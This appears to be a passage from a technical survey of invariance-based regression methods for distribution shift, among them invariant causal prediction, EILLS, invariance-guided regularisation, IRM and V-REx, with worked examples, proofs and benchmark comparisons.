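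where $M_\Delta^+$ is the matrix for which $(b,-1)M_\Delta^+(b,-1)^\top$ equals the new penalty. The result requires finite second moments and a solution $b^*$, but no structural equations, linear relations or unshifted environment. If inner-product invariance holds and $G_\Delta$ is invertible, the limit is again causal. Berarducci and colleagues also list an invariant conditional mean among the conditions, but their proof doesn't use it.

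When the eigenvalues have mixed signs, taking absolute values makes the fit depend on the units of measurement. Suppose the environments differ only in the expected product of two predictors, by 1. The penalty is then $(b_1 - b^*_1)^2 + (b_2 - b^*_2)^2$. If we record the second predictor in units half as large and convert the coefficients back, the penalty becomes $2(b_1 - b^*_1)^2 + \tfrac12(b_2 - b^*_2)^2$. The fits from OLS, anchor regression and DRIG do not depend on the units. Standardising the predictors first removes the dependence, but the choice to standardise also affects the fit.

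### A limit that is robust but not causal

In the simulation mentioned earlier, where the estimates approached $(0.44, -0.92)$ although the causal coefficients are $(1, 0)$, the structural equations are

$$X_1 = H + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + H + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = -Y + \varepsilon_2,$$

with standard normal noise. The second environment adds normal shifts with means 2, 3 and 1 and variances 1, 4 and 1 to $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$. If these shifts are independent, the limit with unlimited data is $(0.59, -0.90)$, so part of the reported value is sampling error. The table compares the risks, including those in an environment that differs from the first by ten times as much, in terms of second moments, as the second does.

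| Coefficients | First environment | Second environment | Ten times the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled OLS, (0.58, −0.79) | 0.82 | 2.24 | 15.0 |
| Robust limit, (0.59, −0.90) | 1.19 | 2.33 | 12.6 |
| Causal, (1, 0) | 2 | 15 | 132 |

The causal coefficients do badly because they ignore $X_2$, which carries most of the information about the shift in $Y$. But pooled OLS also uses $X_2$, and it has lower risk than the robust limit in both training environments. The robust limit does better only once the difference reaches 1.3 times its size in training, and even for very large shifts of the same kind its risk is only about 20% lower. The example clearly shows that robustness and causality are different, but it gives little reason to prefer the penalty to OLS.

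### What the guarantee covers without a causal model

In the same example, the guarantee doesn't cover the second training environment, however large $\gamma$ is. At $b = b^*$ the penalty is zero for every $\gamma$, so the risk of $b^*$ in a protected environment can't exceed its average training risk, which is $(1.19 + 2.33)/2 = 1.76$. In the second training environment its risk is 2.33. The guarantee misses one training environment whenever the two training risks of $b^*$ differ, for instance because the outcome is noisier in one hospital.

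The gap affects the stated worst-case risk but not the estimator. Adding $|R_1(b^*) - R_2(b^*)|$ to the outcome's entry of $M_\Delta^+$ enlarges the set so that it contains both training environments for every $\gamma \ge 1$. This raises the worst-case risk by $\gamma/2$ times the added amount for every $b$, so the best coefficients do not change. In the example, the worst-case risk of $b^*$ at $\gamma = 1$ rises from 1.76 to 2.33.

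A harder problem is knowing whether a new environment belongs to the set. In a linear structural causal model, a large enough $\gamma$ covers future interventions that act in the same way as past ones but more strongly. Without such a model, the two datasets alone define the set, and there is no similar reason to expect the next dataset to fall inside it. In another simulation by Berarducci and colleagues, $Y$ causes $X_2$ in one environment and $X_2$ causes $Y$ in the other. The method returns a limit of $(1.27, -0.19)$ and the formula for the worst case still holds, but a third environment with a different mechanism need not belong to the set. On their single-cell data, by an approximate classification, only 198 of 417 new environments fell inside the set for the chosen $\gamma$.

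Some changes between environments do not show up in the predictors' second moments. In the earlier symptom example with $Z = cY + \eta$, let $c$ be $1$ in one hospital and $-1$ in the other. The symptom has a mean square of 2 in both, so $G_\Delta = 0$, but its expected product with $Y$ changes sign, so $Z_\Delta = 2$. The equation $G_\Delta b = Z_\Delta$ then has no solution and the penalty is undefined. Berarducci and colleagues suggest adding nonlinear functions of the predictors here, assuming that both environments then share one set of coefficients. If the variables are normal, $Z$ has the same distribution in both hospitals but the opposite relation to $Y$, so no function of $Z$ can satisfy this assumption. Pooled OLS gives the symptom a coefficient of zero, which minimises the worst-case risk over the two hospitals.

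## Keeping only the variables whose link to the outcome is stable

Anchor regression and DRIG keep every predictor and change only the coefficients. Their guarantees don't hold when a hospital changes how it records a symptom, because this changes the equation for the symptom. One can instead drop the symptom and keep only predictors whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. This works no matter how the other equations change, but it requires searching through subsets of predictors and loses any information in the dropped variables.

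### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced invariant causal prediction, a method for finding the direct causes of an outcome. Suppose that no environment acts on the outcome itself and that no hidden confounder affects it. The distribution of the outcome given all its direct causes is then the same in every environment. In a linear model, the set $S^*$ of direct causes therefore satisfies the following hypothesis about a subset $S$:

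$$Y^e = \mu + b^\top X^e_S + \varepsilon^e \quad \text{for every } e,$$

where the intercept, the coefficients and the noise distribution don't depend on $e$, and the noise is independent of $X^e_S$.

The method tests this hypothesis for every subset of predictors, including the empty one. A fast version of the test fits OLS to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the others. Several subsets usually pass, and the method reports only the predictors that belong to all of them:

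$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ accepted}} S.$$

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee holds because $S^*$ passes the test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it passes, the intersection contains only variables in $S^*$. Errors in testing other subsets don't affect the guarantee, so the method needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests. Merging several environments into one also preserves the guarantee, but makes the causes harder to find.

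### Why it often returns few variables or none

The guarantee limits false causes but doesn't promise to find true ones. An example from Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, shows how the method can miss them even with unlimited data. Let $X_1$ be a risk factor, $Y$ the severity of a disease and $X_2$ a symptom, with

$$X_1 = \sqrt{0.5}\,\varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \sqrt{0.5}\,\varepsilon_0, \qquad X_2 = s_e Y + \varepsilon_2,$$

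where the noise terms are independent standard normal variables and $s_e$ depends on the hospital. The table shows the OLS fits in two hospitals with $s_e = 1$ and $s_e = 2$.

| Predictors | Coefficients, $s_e = 1$ | Coefficients, $s_e = 2$ | Residual variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 and 1 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $X_2$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.2 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 and 0.17 |

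Both the empty set and $\{X_1\}$ are invariant, so their intersection is empty. The hospitals differ only in the symptom, which is an effect of the disease. That difference can rule out the symptom as a cause but can't confirm the risk factor as one. If the risk factor also varied more in one hospital than in the other, severity would too. The empty set would then fail its test, and the method would find $X_1$.

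Peters and colleagues prove that the data identify every direct cause if each predictor is the sole target of an intervention in at least one environment. A single perturbed environment is also enough if it disturbs the noise of all predictors independently. Real environments often differ in fewer ways. Correlated predictors can also substitute for one another, and if two subsets that share no predictors both pass, the result is empty. In small samples, the tests have little power, so many subsets pass.

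Hidden confounding, by contrast, usually makes every subset fail. In the gene example, the regression of $Y$ on $X$ has slope 2 in both batches, but its intercept is $-1$ in one and $1$ in the other. The empty set fails too, because the average of $Y$ differs between batches. Peters and colleagues describe an extension that requires only $Y - b^\top X$ to have the same distribution in every environment, which is true here for the causal coefficient of 1. However, OLS no longer gives the candidate coefficients, so they require a separate search for each subset.

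The number of subsets also grows from about a million with 20 predictors to about a trillion with 40. Analysts can limit the size of the subsets or first use the lasso to shorten the list of predictors.

An empty result contains no false claims about the causes, but it doesn't help with prediction. In the two hospitals, a constant prediction has a risk of 1, compared with 0.5 for the regression on $X_1$ and an average of 0.26 for pooled OLS on both predictors.

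### Environment invariant linear least squares

Fan and colleagues look for the invariant subset that predicts best, instead of intersecting all of them. Their method, environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), minimises

$$\sum_e w_e R_e(b) + \gamma \sum_{j:\, b_j \neq 0}\; \sum_e w_e\, \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[X^e_j\,(Y^e - b^\top X^e)\big]\Big)^2.$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is pooled OLS. The penalty applies only to predictors with a nonzero coefficient and measures each one's remaining correlation with the prediction error within each environment. Dropping a variable removes its part of the penalty, but the risk term discourages dropping all of them.

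In the example, pooled OLS gives $(0.53, 0.32)$. The expected product of the symptom and the error is $0.105$ in one hospital and $-0.105$ in the other. These values cancel in the pooled data, but the penalty squares them before averaging. As $\gamma$ increases, the fit at first moves only slightly, to about $(0.62, 0.28)$. At $\gamma \approx 17$ it jumps to $(1, 0)$, which has a higher average risk but no penalty. The empty model has no penalty either, but its risk of 1 is too high for it to be chosen.

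The method is meant for settings without hidden confounders. Unlike DRIG, it pushes the expected products of the predictors and the error to zero. In the gene example, this product is 2 at the causal coefficient, so the penalty favours the OLS coefficient instead.

A predictor is spurious if its expected product with $\varepsilon$, the error of the causal coefficients, isn't zero when averaged over the environments. EILLS finds the right coefficients if, for every subset containing a spurious predictor, OLS on that subset gives different coefficients in at least two environments. This identification condition can hold with only two environments, whatever the number of predictors. It holds with $s_e = 1$ and $s_e = 2$, because the last two rows of the table have different coefficients.

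With $s_e = 1/2$ and $s_e = 2$, it fails. The regression on the symptom alone then has a coefficient of 0.4 in both hospitals. Its average risk is 0.5, the same as that of the regression on the risk factor, so EILLS can't distinguish the two regressions even with unlimited data. Adding a third hospital with $s_e = 1$ would distinguish them. Comparing residual variances between the two hospitals would too, since they are 0.8 and 0.2 for the symptom, but EILLS doesn't make this comparison.

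The penalty also has to be large enough. The required $\gamma$ depends on the squared average bias that the spurious predictors cause, relative to how much the bias varies between environments. In this example, it is of order

$$\left(\frac{s_1 + s_2}{s_1 - s_2}\right)^2,$$

which is 9 for strengths of 1 and 2 but 441 for strengths of 1 and 1.1. Nearly identical hospitals therefore require a much stronger penalty and more data.

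If the required $\gamma$ is moderate and the causal coefficients aren't too small, the estimation error with $p$ predictors and $n$ cases in each of $K$ environments is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nK}} + \frac{p}{n}.$$

The square-root term is the usual rate for OLS on all $nK$ cases when no predictor is spurious. It is the larger of the two terms unless there are more than $n/p$ environments, so searching for stable variables reduces statistical accuracy only slightly.

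Fan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 12 predictors, including three causes of the outcome and three spurious predictors that were effects of it. With 200 cases per environment, the squared error of the coefficients was about 0.1 for EILLS and 4 for pooled OLS, and more data didn't reduce the error of pooled OLS. Invariant causal prediction still missed causes with 1,000 cases. In one run with 300 cases, EILLS kept all three causes and dropped the three effects for any $\gamma$ between 15 and 3,000. Above about 4,000 it kept only one cause, because sample correlations are never exactly zero and a very large penalty therefore removes even correct variables.

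These results concern how well the methods recover the causal coefficients. Fan and colleagues also prove that these coefficients minimise the worst-case risk over all distributions in which the outcome has the same conditional mean given the causes and the noise variance is bounded. This set includes data distributions from hospitals where the symptom's link to the disease has reversed.

### Why the search is hard

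The original algorithm for EILLS searches through all subsets of the predictors, so its running time grows exponentially with their number. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time in general unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

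Gu and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide, given the exact second moments of two environments, whether there is a nonempty subset of predictors for which OLS gives the same nonzero coefficients in both. A fast algorithm for this problem would also solve 3SAT quickly. 3SAT is a standard hard problem that asks whether one can set true-or-false variables so that every clause holds, meaning that at least one of the clause's three conditions is true.

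The proof turns a 3SAT problem with $k$ clauses into a regression with $7k+1$ predictors. Each of the seven assignments that satisfy a clause gets its own predictor. In the first environment, the predictors are uncorrelated and all have a coefficient of 1, so an invariant subset must also have coefficients of 1 in the second environment. In the second environment, two predictors are correlated more strongly if they represent contradictory assignments, and this moves their coefficients away from 1. The extra predictor ensures that an invariant subset contains exactly one assignment for each clause. Each invariant subset then corresponds to one solution of the 3SAT problem.

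Gu and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even when the identification condition of EILLS holds, though this version of the result uses a randomised reduction. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on having many invariant subsets to choose from, or on data that don't identify the answer. Approximate answers are also hard to compute. If P ≠ NP, then for $d$ predictors and any fixed $\epsilon > 0$, no fast algorithm can guarantee a relative prediction error below $d^{-\epsilon}$. Collecting more data wouldn't help, since the problem already assumes exact second moments.

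This is a worst-case result, and many real datasets may be much easier. Fan and colleagues report simulations with 70 predictors in which they replaced the exact search with a continuous approximation and used gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find the best subset. Anchor regression, the causal Dantzig and DRIG avoid the search altogether but require stronger assumptions about how environments differ.

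### A compromise between prediction and stability

Gu and colleagues also propose an estimator, invariance-guided regularisation, that doesn't have to keep or drop each variable entirely. With environments of equal weight and predictors scaled to have a mean square of 1 in the pooled data, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\bar R(b) + \gamma \sum_j v_j\,|b_j|,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average risk. The weight $v_j$ measures how unstable predictor $j$ is. To compute it, one takes each subset of at most $k$ predictors that includes $j$, fits OLS in each environment and in the pooled data, and finds the root mean squared difference between the two sets of predictions. The smallest such difference is $v_j$. After this step, the problem is a lasso with unequal penalties, which computers solve quickly.

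In the two-hospital example with $k = 1$, the risk factor has $v_1 = 0$, so it is not penalized, and the symptom has $v_2 \approx 0.085$. As $\gamma$ grows, the symptom's coefficient falls linearly from 0.32 to zero at $\gamma \approx 4.7$, while the risk factor's coefficient rises from 0.53 to 1. The table compares the start, midpoint and end of this path for a new hospital with a different symptom strength $s$.

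| $s$ in the new hospital | Pooled OLS (0.53, 0.32) | Midpoint (0.76, 0.16) | Causal (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Pooled OLS has a lower risk than the causal coefficients for any $s$ between about 0.51 and 4.2. Dropping the symptom would lower the risk only if the symptom's link to the disease fell to about half its lowest training value or rose to more than double its highest. The midpoint has only a slightly higher risk than pooled OLS in hospitals like those in the training data, and it limits how much the risk grows in hospitals that differ from them.

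Gu and colleagues prove that, for every $\gamma$, the estimator minimises the largest value of the risk minus $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$ over a protected set of distributions. In this set, the second moments of the predictors are fixed, and each expected product $\mathbb{E}[X_jY]$ can differ from its pooled value by up to $\gamma v_j$. The estimator guards against changes in how the predictors relate to the outcome, whereas the penalties in anchor regression and DRIG guard against larger versions of the shifts seen in training. With a large enough $\gamma$, the estimator recovers the causal coefficients if the identification condition of EILLS holds and every cause belongs to some invariant subset of at most $k$ predictors. If the causes are uncorrelated with one another, $k = 1$ is enough.

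Gu and colleagues predicted the daily returns of two real estate companies from the previous day's returns of 100 large stocks and the same day's returns of the other 99. They used two 100-day periods as training environments, chose the penalties on the next 200 days, and tested on four later 100-day periods. The table shows the share of variance explained in the worst test period, averaged over 100 random subsamples of the training days. A negative value means the method did worse than always predicting zero.

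| Method | American Tower | Simon Property Group |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance-guided regularisation | 0.131 | 0.048 |
| Causal Dantzig | −0.150 | −0.006 |
| Anchor regression / lasso | −0.199 | −0.018 |
| DRIG | −0.553 | −0.201 |

Gu and colleagues centred the data within each period, which left no differences in averages for anchor regression to penalise. Its row therefore reports what is in effect a pooled lasso, the natural substitute for OLS when there are 199 predictors and 180 training days. Invariance-guided regularisation clearly beat the lasso here, while DRIG did worse. But all 100 repetitions use the same four test periods, so they are weak evidence of how the ranking would change in other years.

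### Do causal predictors work better on real tables?

The comparison by Nastl and Hardt seriously challenges the idea of keeping only causal variables. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural split into domains, such as racial groups for diabetes. They sorted the predictors using published research and a medical practitioner's advice.

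A predictor counted as causal if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected it. A wider "arguably causal" group added predictors that plausibly affected the outcome and those that might also be affected by it. Of 25 predictors of diabetes, four counted as causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 were at least arguably causal. Another six, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes. In two intensive-care tasks, only five of 7,491 predictors counted as causal.

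Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, mostly decision-tree ensembles and neural networks, and selected them by their accuracy in the original domains. The main results were:

| Comparison | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All predictors at least as accurate as the causal ones in new domains, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Causal predictors often did little more than predict the most common class | 7 of 16 |
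| All predictors lost significantly less accuracy between domains than the causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Adding effects of the outcome to the causal predictors improved accuracy in new domains | 5 of 5 |

Methods that search for invariance automatically did no better. Invariant causal prediction returned no variables in five of six tasks. Invariant risk minimisation learns a transformation of the predictors instead of selecting them. Neither it nor four related methods ever outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal predictors.

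*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* traces the result to which variables were labelled causal. In the income task, place of birth and race were labelled causal, but their relation to income changed a lot between domains. The same was true of age and of cognitive and visual difficulties in a task about public health insurance. For many predictors not labelled causal, the relation to the outcome hardly changed. The paper attributes this to either incorrect labels or unmeasured confounders.

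Nastl and Hardt also tested whether their results depended on which predictors they had labeled as causal. They removed causal predictors one at a time, added others to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random subsets in each task. Almost none of the resulting sets beat the full set in new domains. The exceptions all came from a task about students' answers, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy, although that skill is surely a cause of whether the answer is correct. The random subsets are weaker evidence than they may seem, since even 25 predictors have more than 33 million subsets. A better stable subset could exist, but neither experts nor the available algorithms found one.

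The other reply is that the domains may not have differed enough. Salaudeen (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that a benchmark can reveal the advantage of causal methods only if the non-causal associations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. A simulation in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* illustrates such a reversal. Its outcome is

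$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise},$$

with $s = 1$ in training and $s = -1$ in the test data. A regression on $x$ alone then does better than one that also uses $r$. But if $x$ and $r$ are independent, the full regression has the lower risk whenever $s$ stays above $1/2$, so a moderate weakening isn't enough. In this equation, $r$ also acts directly on the outcome, even though the simulation treats it as non-causal. The example therefore supports choosing stable predictors, which need not be the causal ones.

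Nastl and Hardt agree that causal predictors outperform the full set only when the shift is strong, and their simulations show this. But they dispute that such shifts, together with a stable causal mechanism, are common in real tabular data. Their evidence supports using all available predictors by default for similar problems, though it bears less directly on linear regression. It also doesn't establish how the models would perform in the worst domain they might encounter, because the study measured accuracy only in particular new domains.

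### Using a few outcomes from the new environment

A small sample of known outcomes from the new environment can help the analyst decide whether to keep a doubtful variable. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) studies this for linear regression. The analyst starts with $m$ subsets of variables that might be invariant, fits a model to each on plentiful training data, and then uses $n_Q$ cases from the new environment to choose between the models or combine them.

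What matters is the gap between the best candidate's risk in the new environment and the risks of the others. If every gap is at least of order

$$\frac{\log m}{n_Q},$$

the method of Kostin and colleagues can match the best candidate, provided that there are enough training data and the predictors' distribution hasn't changed too much. It also avoids doing worse than a model fitted only to the new cases. If the gaps are smaller, no method can reliably exploit the list. Simple cross-validation may need gaps of order $1/\sqrt{n_Q}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a gap of 0.05 then takes 400 new cases to detect instead of 20.

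Kostin and colleagues also show that, in linear structural causal models, large shifts produce large gaps in risk between candidate models. In the two-hospital example, suppose the candidates are pooled OLS with both predictors and the regression on the risk factor alone. If the symptom's link has reversed to $s = -1$, their risks differ by 0.78, and a handful of patients with known outcomes could be enough to show that the symptom is misleading. At $s = 0.5$ the difference is only 0.004. Detecting it would take hundreds of patients, but choosing the wrong model would barely increase the risk.

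## Invariant risk minimisation in the linear case

Searching for stable variables makes sense only if each variable is either entirely stable or entirely unstable. In many datasets, the stable information lies in combinations of variables. For example, no single pixel in a photograph contains the shape of an animal. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed learning a representation (a transformation of the predictors) on which the same regression is optimal in every environment. They designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for neural networks, but its main strengths and failures appear even in linear regressions with two predictors.

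### The aim and the practical penalty

Let $\Phi$ be the representation and $w$ the regression that predicts the outcome from it. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

With squared error and no restriction on $w$, the constraint requires the average outcome at each value of $\Phi(X)$ to be the same in every environment where that value occurs.

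The constraint is hard to handle because it contains a separate minimisation for each environment. A simpler approach is to penalise the distance between $w$ and the regression that fits each environment best, but Arjovsky and colleagues show that this penalty is a poor guide near the correct solution. As the representation shrinks an unstable predictor towards zero, the best regression compensates with a larger and larger coefficient, so the penalty grows without bound. It then drops to zero when the predictor is removed completely.

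Their practical version, IRMv1, avoids this by fixing the regression as multiplication by a dummy scale $w = 1$. It penalises the squared slope of each environment's risk with respect to that scale. For a linear predictor the objective is

$$\sum_e \Big[ R_e(b) + \gamma \Big( \tfrac{d}{dw} R_e(w\,b)\Big|_{w=1} \Big)^2 \Big], \qquad \tfrac{d}{dw} R_e(w\,b)\Big|_{w=1} = 2\,\big(b^\top G_e\, b - b^\top Z_e\big).$$

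At $\gamma = 0$ this is pooled OLS with equal weights. The slope is zero if multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not lower the risk in any environment. Equivalently, regressing the outcome on the predictions without an intercept gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment where the predictions are not all zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a coefficient vector $b$ combines some linear representation with a regression that is optimal in every environment if and only if all these slopes are zero. Each environment contributes one quadratic equation, whose solutions form an ellipsoid. With an unlimited penalty, the fit must lie where all the ellipsoids meet. They always meet at $b = 0$. Other meeting points can be isolated from one another, so where a numerical search ends may depend on where it starts.

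IRMv1 requires only that the prediction error be uncorrelated with the prediction in each environment. This single equation per environment is a weak requirement. EILLS, the method for selecting stable variables, requires the error to be uncorrelated with each predictor it keeps.

### The first example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the method with a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$ of the outcome:

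$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2.$$

The first two noise terms have variance $\sigma^2$, which depends on the environment, and $\varepsilon_2$ always has variance 1. OLS on both predictors gives

$$b_{\text{OLS}} = \Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1},\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\Big).$$

As $\sigma^2$ grows, the effect $X_2$ becomes more precise, relative to the cause $X_1$, as a measurement of the outcome, so OLS shifts weight to $X_2$. OLS on $X_2$ alone gives $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$, which also changes with $\sigma^2$. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same coefficient in every environment, so the stable solution is $(1, 0)$.

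The training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. All second moments are linear in $\sigma^2$, so pooled OLS equals the fit for $\sigma^2 = 15$, which is $(0.06, 0.94)$. For IRMv1, the condition in each environment is

$$\sigma^2\,\big(b_1^2 + 2b_1b_2 + 2b_2^2 - b_1 - 2b_2\big) + b_2^2 = 0.$$

This can hold for two values of $\sigma^2$ only if the bracket and $b_2^2$ are both zero. The solutions are $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and $(1,0)$ has the lower risk. With unlimited data, two environments are therefore enough for IRMv1 to find the stable coefficients as $\gamma$ grows.

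However, the coefficient $b_2$ of $X_2$ shrinks slowly as $\gamma$ increases, because close to the solution the penalty grows only with the fourth power of $b_2$, while the training risk falls in proportion to $b_2$. The coefficient is still 0.23 at $\gamma = 1{,}000$ and 0.026 at $\gamma = 1{,}000{,}000$.

The stable coefficients also have much higher risk in the training environments, at 10 and 20, against 0.92 and 0.96 for pooled OLS. Arjovsky and colleagues justify them by their worst-case risk over a very large set of environments, in which the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ may change in any way and the noise in $Y$ may vary within a finite range. No other linear predictor has bounded risk over that set. For smaller changes, OLS often has lower risk. For example, if $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the new environment adds a constant to $X_2$, the stable coefficients have lower risk only when the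 constant exceeds 3.2, or about 0.7 standard deviations of $X_2$.

### Why equal risks lead to a different predictor

One might instead look for coefficients that predict equally well in every environment. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) describe such a variant of IRM, which penalises the variance of the risk across environments. Krueger and colleagues proposed this method, usually called V-REx, for variance risk extrapolation.

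In the first example, the stable predictor's risk is $\sigma^2$ itself. Its training risks have a variance of 25, while those of pooled OLS are almost equal, so V-REx moves away from the stable answer. The risk of any $b$ is

$$\sigma^2\big[(1-b_1-b_2)^2 + (1-b_2)^2\big] + b_2^2,$$

which doesn't depend on $\sigma^2$ only if $b = (0,1)$. With an unlimited penalty, V-REx simply uses the effect as the prediction. DRIG has the same limit here, since it penalises the rise in risk from the less noisy environment to the noisier one. The table compares the three predictors.

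| New environment | Pooled OLS (0.06, 0.94) | IRM (1, 0) | V-REx (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ | 0.88 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\sigma^2 = 10$ | 0.92 | 10 | 1 |
| $\sigma^2 = 20$ | 0.96 | 20 | 1 |
| $\sigma^2 = 100$ | 1.27 | 100 | 1 |
| $\sigma^2 = 10$, $X_2$ raised by 5 | 22.9 | 10 | 26 |
| $\sigma^2 = 10$, $X_2 = -Y + \varepsilon_2$ | 73.6 | 10 | 81 |

V-REx gives the right protection if future environments differ in the same way as the training environments did, and it beats pooled OLS once $\sigma^2$ exceeds 31. IRM protects against changes in how $X_2$ arises from $Y$, although no such change occurred in training. Preferring $(1, 0)$ thus depends on a belief about the future that we can't confirm from the two training datasets.

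Under hidden confounding the comparison reverses, and V-REx finds the causal coefficient while IRMv1 does not. Suppose the gene example has one unshifted environment and one in which the batch effect adds 1 to the mean square of $X$. The OLS coefficients are then 2 and 1.67. With a single predictor, the IRMv1 condition requires $b$ to be zero or to equal the OLS coefficient in every environment. Since the two OLS coefficients differ, only $b = 0$ satisfies it. The risks are equal only at the causal coefficient of 1, which V-REx finds. IRM thus needs a stable part of the data without hidden confounding, while V-REx needs a constant noise level in the outcome.

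*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) points out that conditions on the coefficients alone may be met by more sets of predictors, and may therefore require stronger assumptions to identify the causes. Adding a condition on the risks would exclude some false candidates, but in the first example it would also exclude the correct one.

### How many environments are enough

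In general, two environments don't suffice. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues assumes that $Y = b^{*\top}X + \varepsilon$, where the noise has mean zero and is independent of the stable part $b^{*\top}X$, though it may be correlated with the other information in the $d$ predictors. Suppose that a linear representation $\Phi$ of rank $r$ has the same optimal regression in every training environment, and let $b$ be the resulting coefficient vector. The usual least-squares equations then give

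$$\Phi\,\big(G_e\,(b - b^*) - \mathbb{E}[X^e\varepsilon^e]\big) = 0 \quad\text{for every } e.$$

A matrix of rank $r$ sends only a space of dimension $d - r$ to zero. If the vectors in the large brackets span more dimensions than that whenever $b \ne b^*$, the equations can hold only for $b = b^*$. Roughly

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

environments are enough for this, except in cases of probability zero. The first $d-r$ environments fill the space that $\Phi$ can send to zero, and the other $d/r$ rule out exceptions for particular values of $b$. For a representation of rank 1 and 20 predictors, the formula gives 39 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic, and their own first example needs two environments where the formula gives three.

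Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the theorem takes the rank as given, although nothing in the IRM objective controls it. They prove a sharper result for a binary outcome $y = \pm1$. Given $y$, the stable variables are normal with mean $y\mu_c$ and a fixed variance. The $q$ spurious variables are normal with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, both of which depend on the environment. The predictors are an invertible linear function of all these variables, and the amount of data is unlimited. With $K$ training environments:

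- If $K > q$, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero regression ignores the spurious variables, apart from degenerate cases.
- If $K \le q$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses the spurious variables, and has a lower training risk than the best stable predictor.

IRM minimises the training risk subject to the constraint, so in the second case its exact solution relies on spurious variables. The proof combines them into a single variable that looks stable. It chooses a direction $p$ such that

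$$p^\top \mu_e = m\,\sigma_e^2 \quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

Given $y$, the combined variable then has mean $y\,m\,\sigma_e^2$ and a variance proportional to $\sigma_e^2$. Its best weight depends on the ratio of these two quantities, so $\sigma_e^2$ cancels. There are $K$ equations for the $q + 1$ unknowns in $p$ and $m$, so a nonzero solution always exists if $K \le q$. With $q + 1$ environments, there is generally no nonzero solution.

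The theorem concerns classification, but the same thing can happen in regression. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the disease severity $Y$ had a risk factor $X_1$ and a symptom. Suppose there are now two symptoms, with strengths 1 and 2 in the first hospital and 2 and 1 in the second. Each symptom depends on $Y$ differently in the two hospitals, but their sum is $3Y$ plus noise in both. OLS on $X_1$ and this sum gives the coefficients $(0.31, 0.23)$ in both hospitals, with a risk of 0.15 instead of 0.5 for $X_1$ alone. $X_1$, the sum and $Y$ have the same joint distribution in both hospitals, so comparing these variables between the two cannot reveal a problem. In a third hospital where both strengths are $-1$, the same coefficients would have a risk of 1.84.

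With five stable and five spurious variables, the condition of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires six environments, and the formula of Arjovsky and colleagues gives seven for a representation of rank 5. Analysts rarely know how many spurious dimensions there are, and if there are dozens, a handful of hospitals won't be enough.

### When the practical penalty accepts an unstable predictor

More environments don't always help IRMv1. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give an example with two predictors in which IRMv1 produces the wrong coefficients even with unlimited data. The outcome $Y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. $X_1$ is a copy of $Y$ with its sign flipped with probability $0.1$, and $X_2$ is a copy with its sign flipped with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment. The training environments have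 $\beta_e = 0.2$ and $\beta_e = 0.25$.

Write $a = 0.8$ for $\mathbb{E}[X_1Y]$ and $c_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$ for $\mathbb{E}[X_2Y]$. The IRMv1 condition is then

$$b_1^2 + b_2^2 + 2a\,c_e\,b_1b_2 = a\,b_1 + c_e\,b_2.$$

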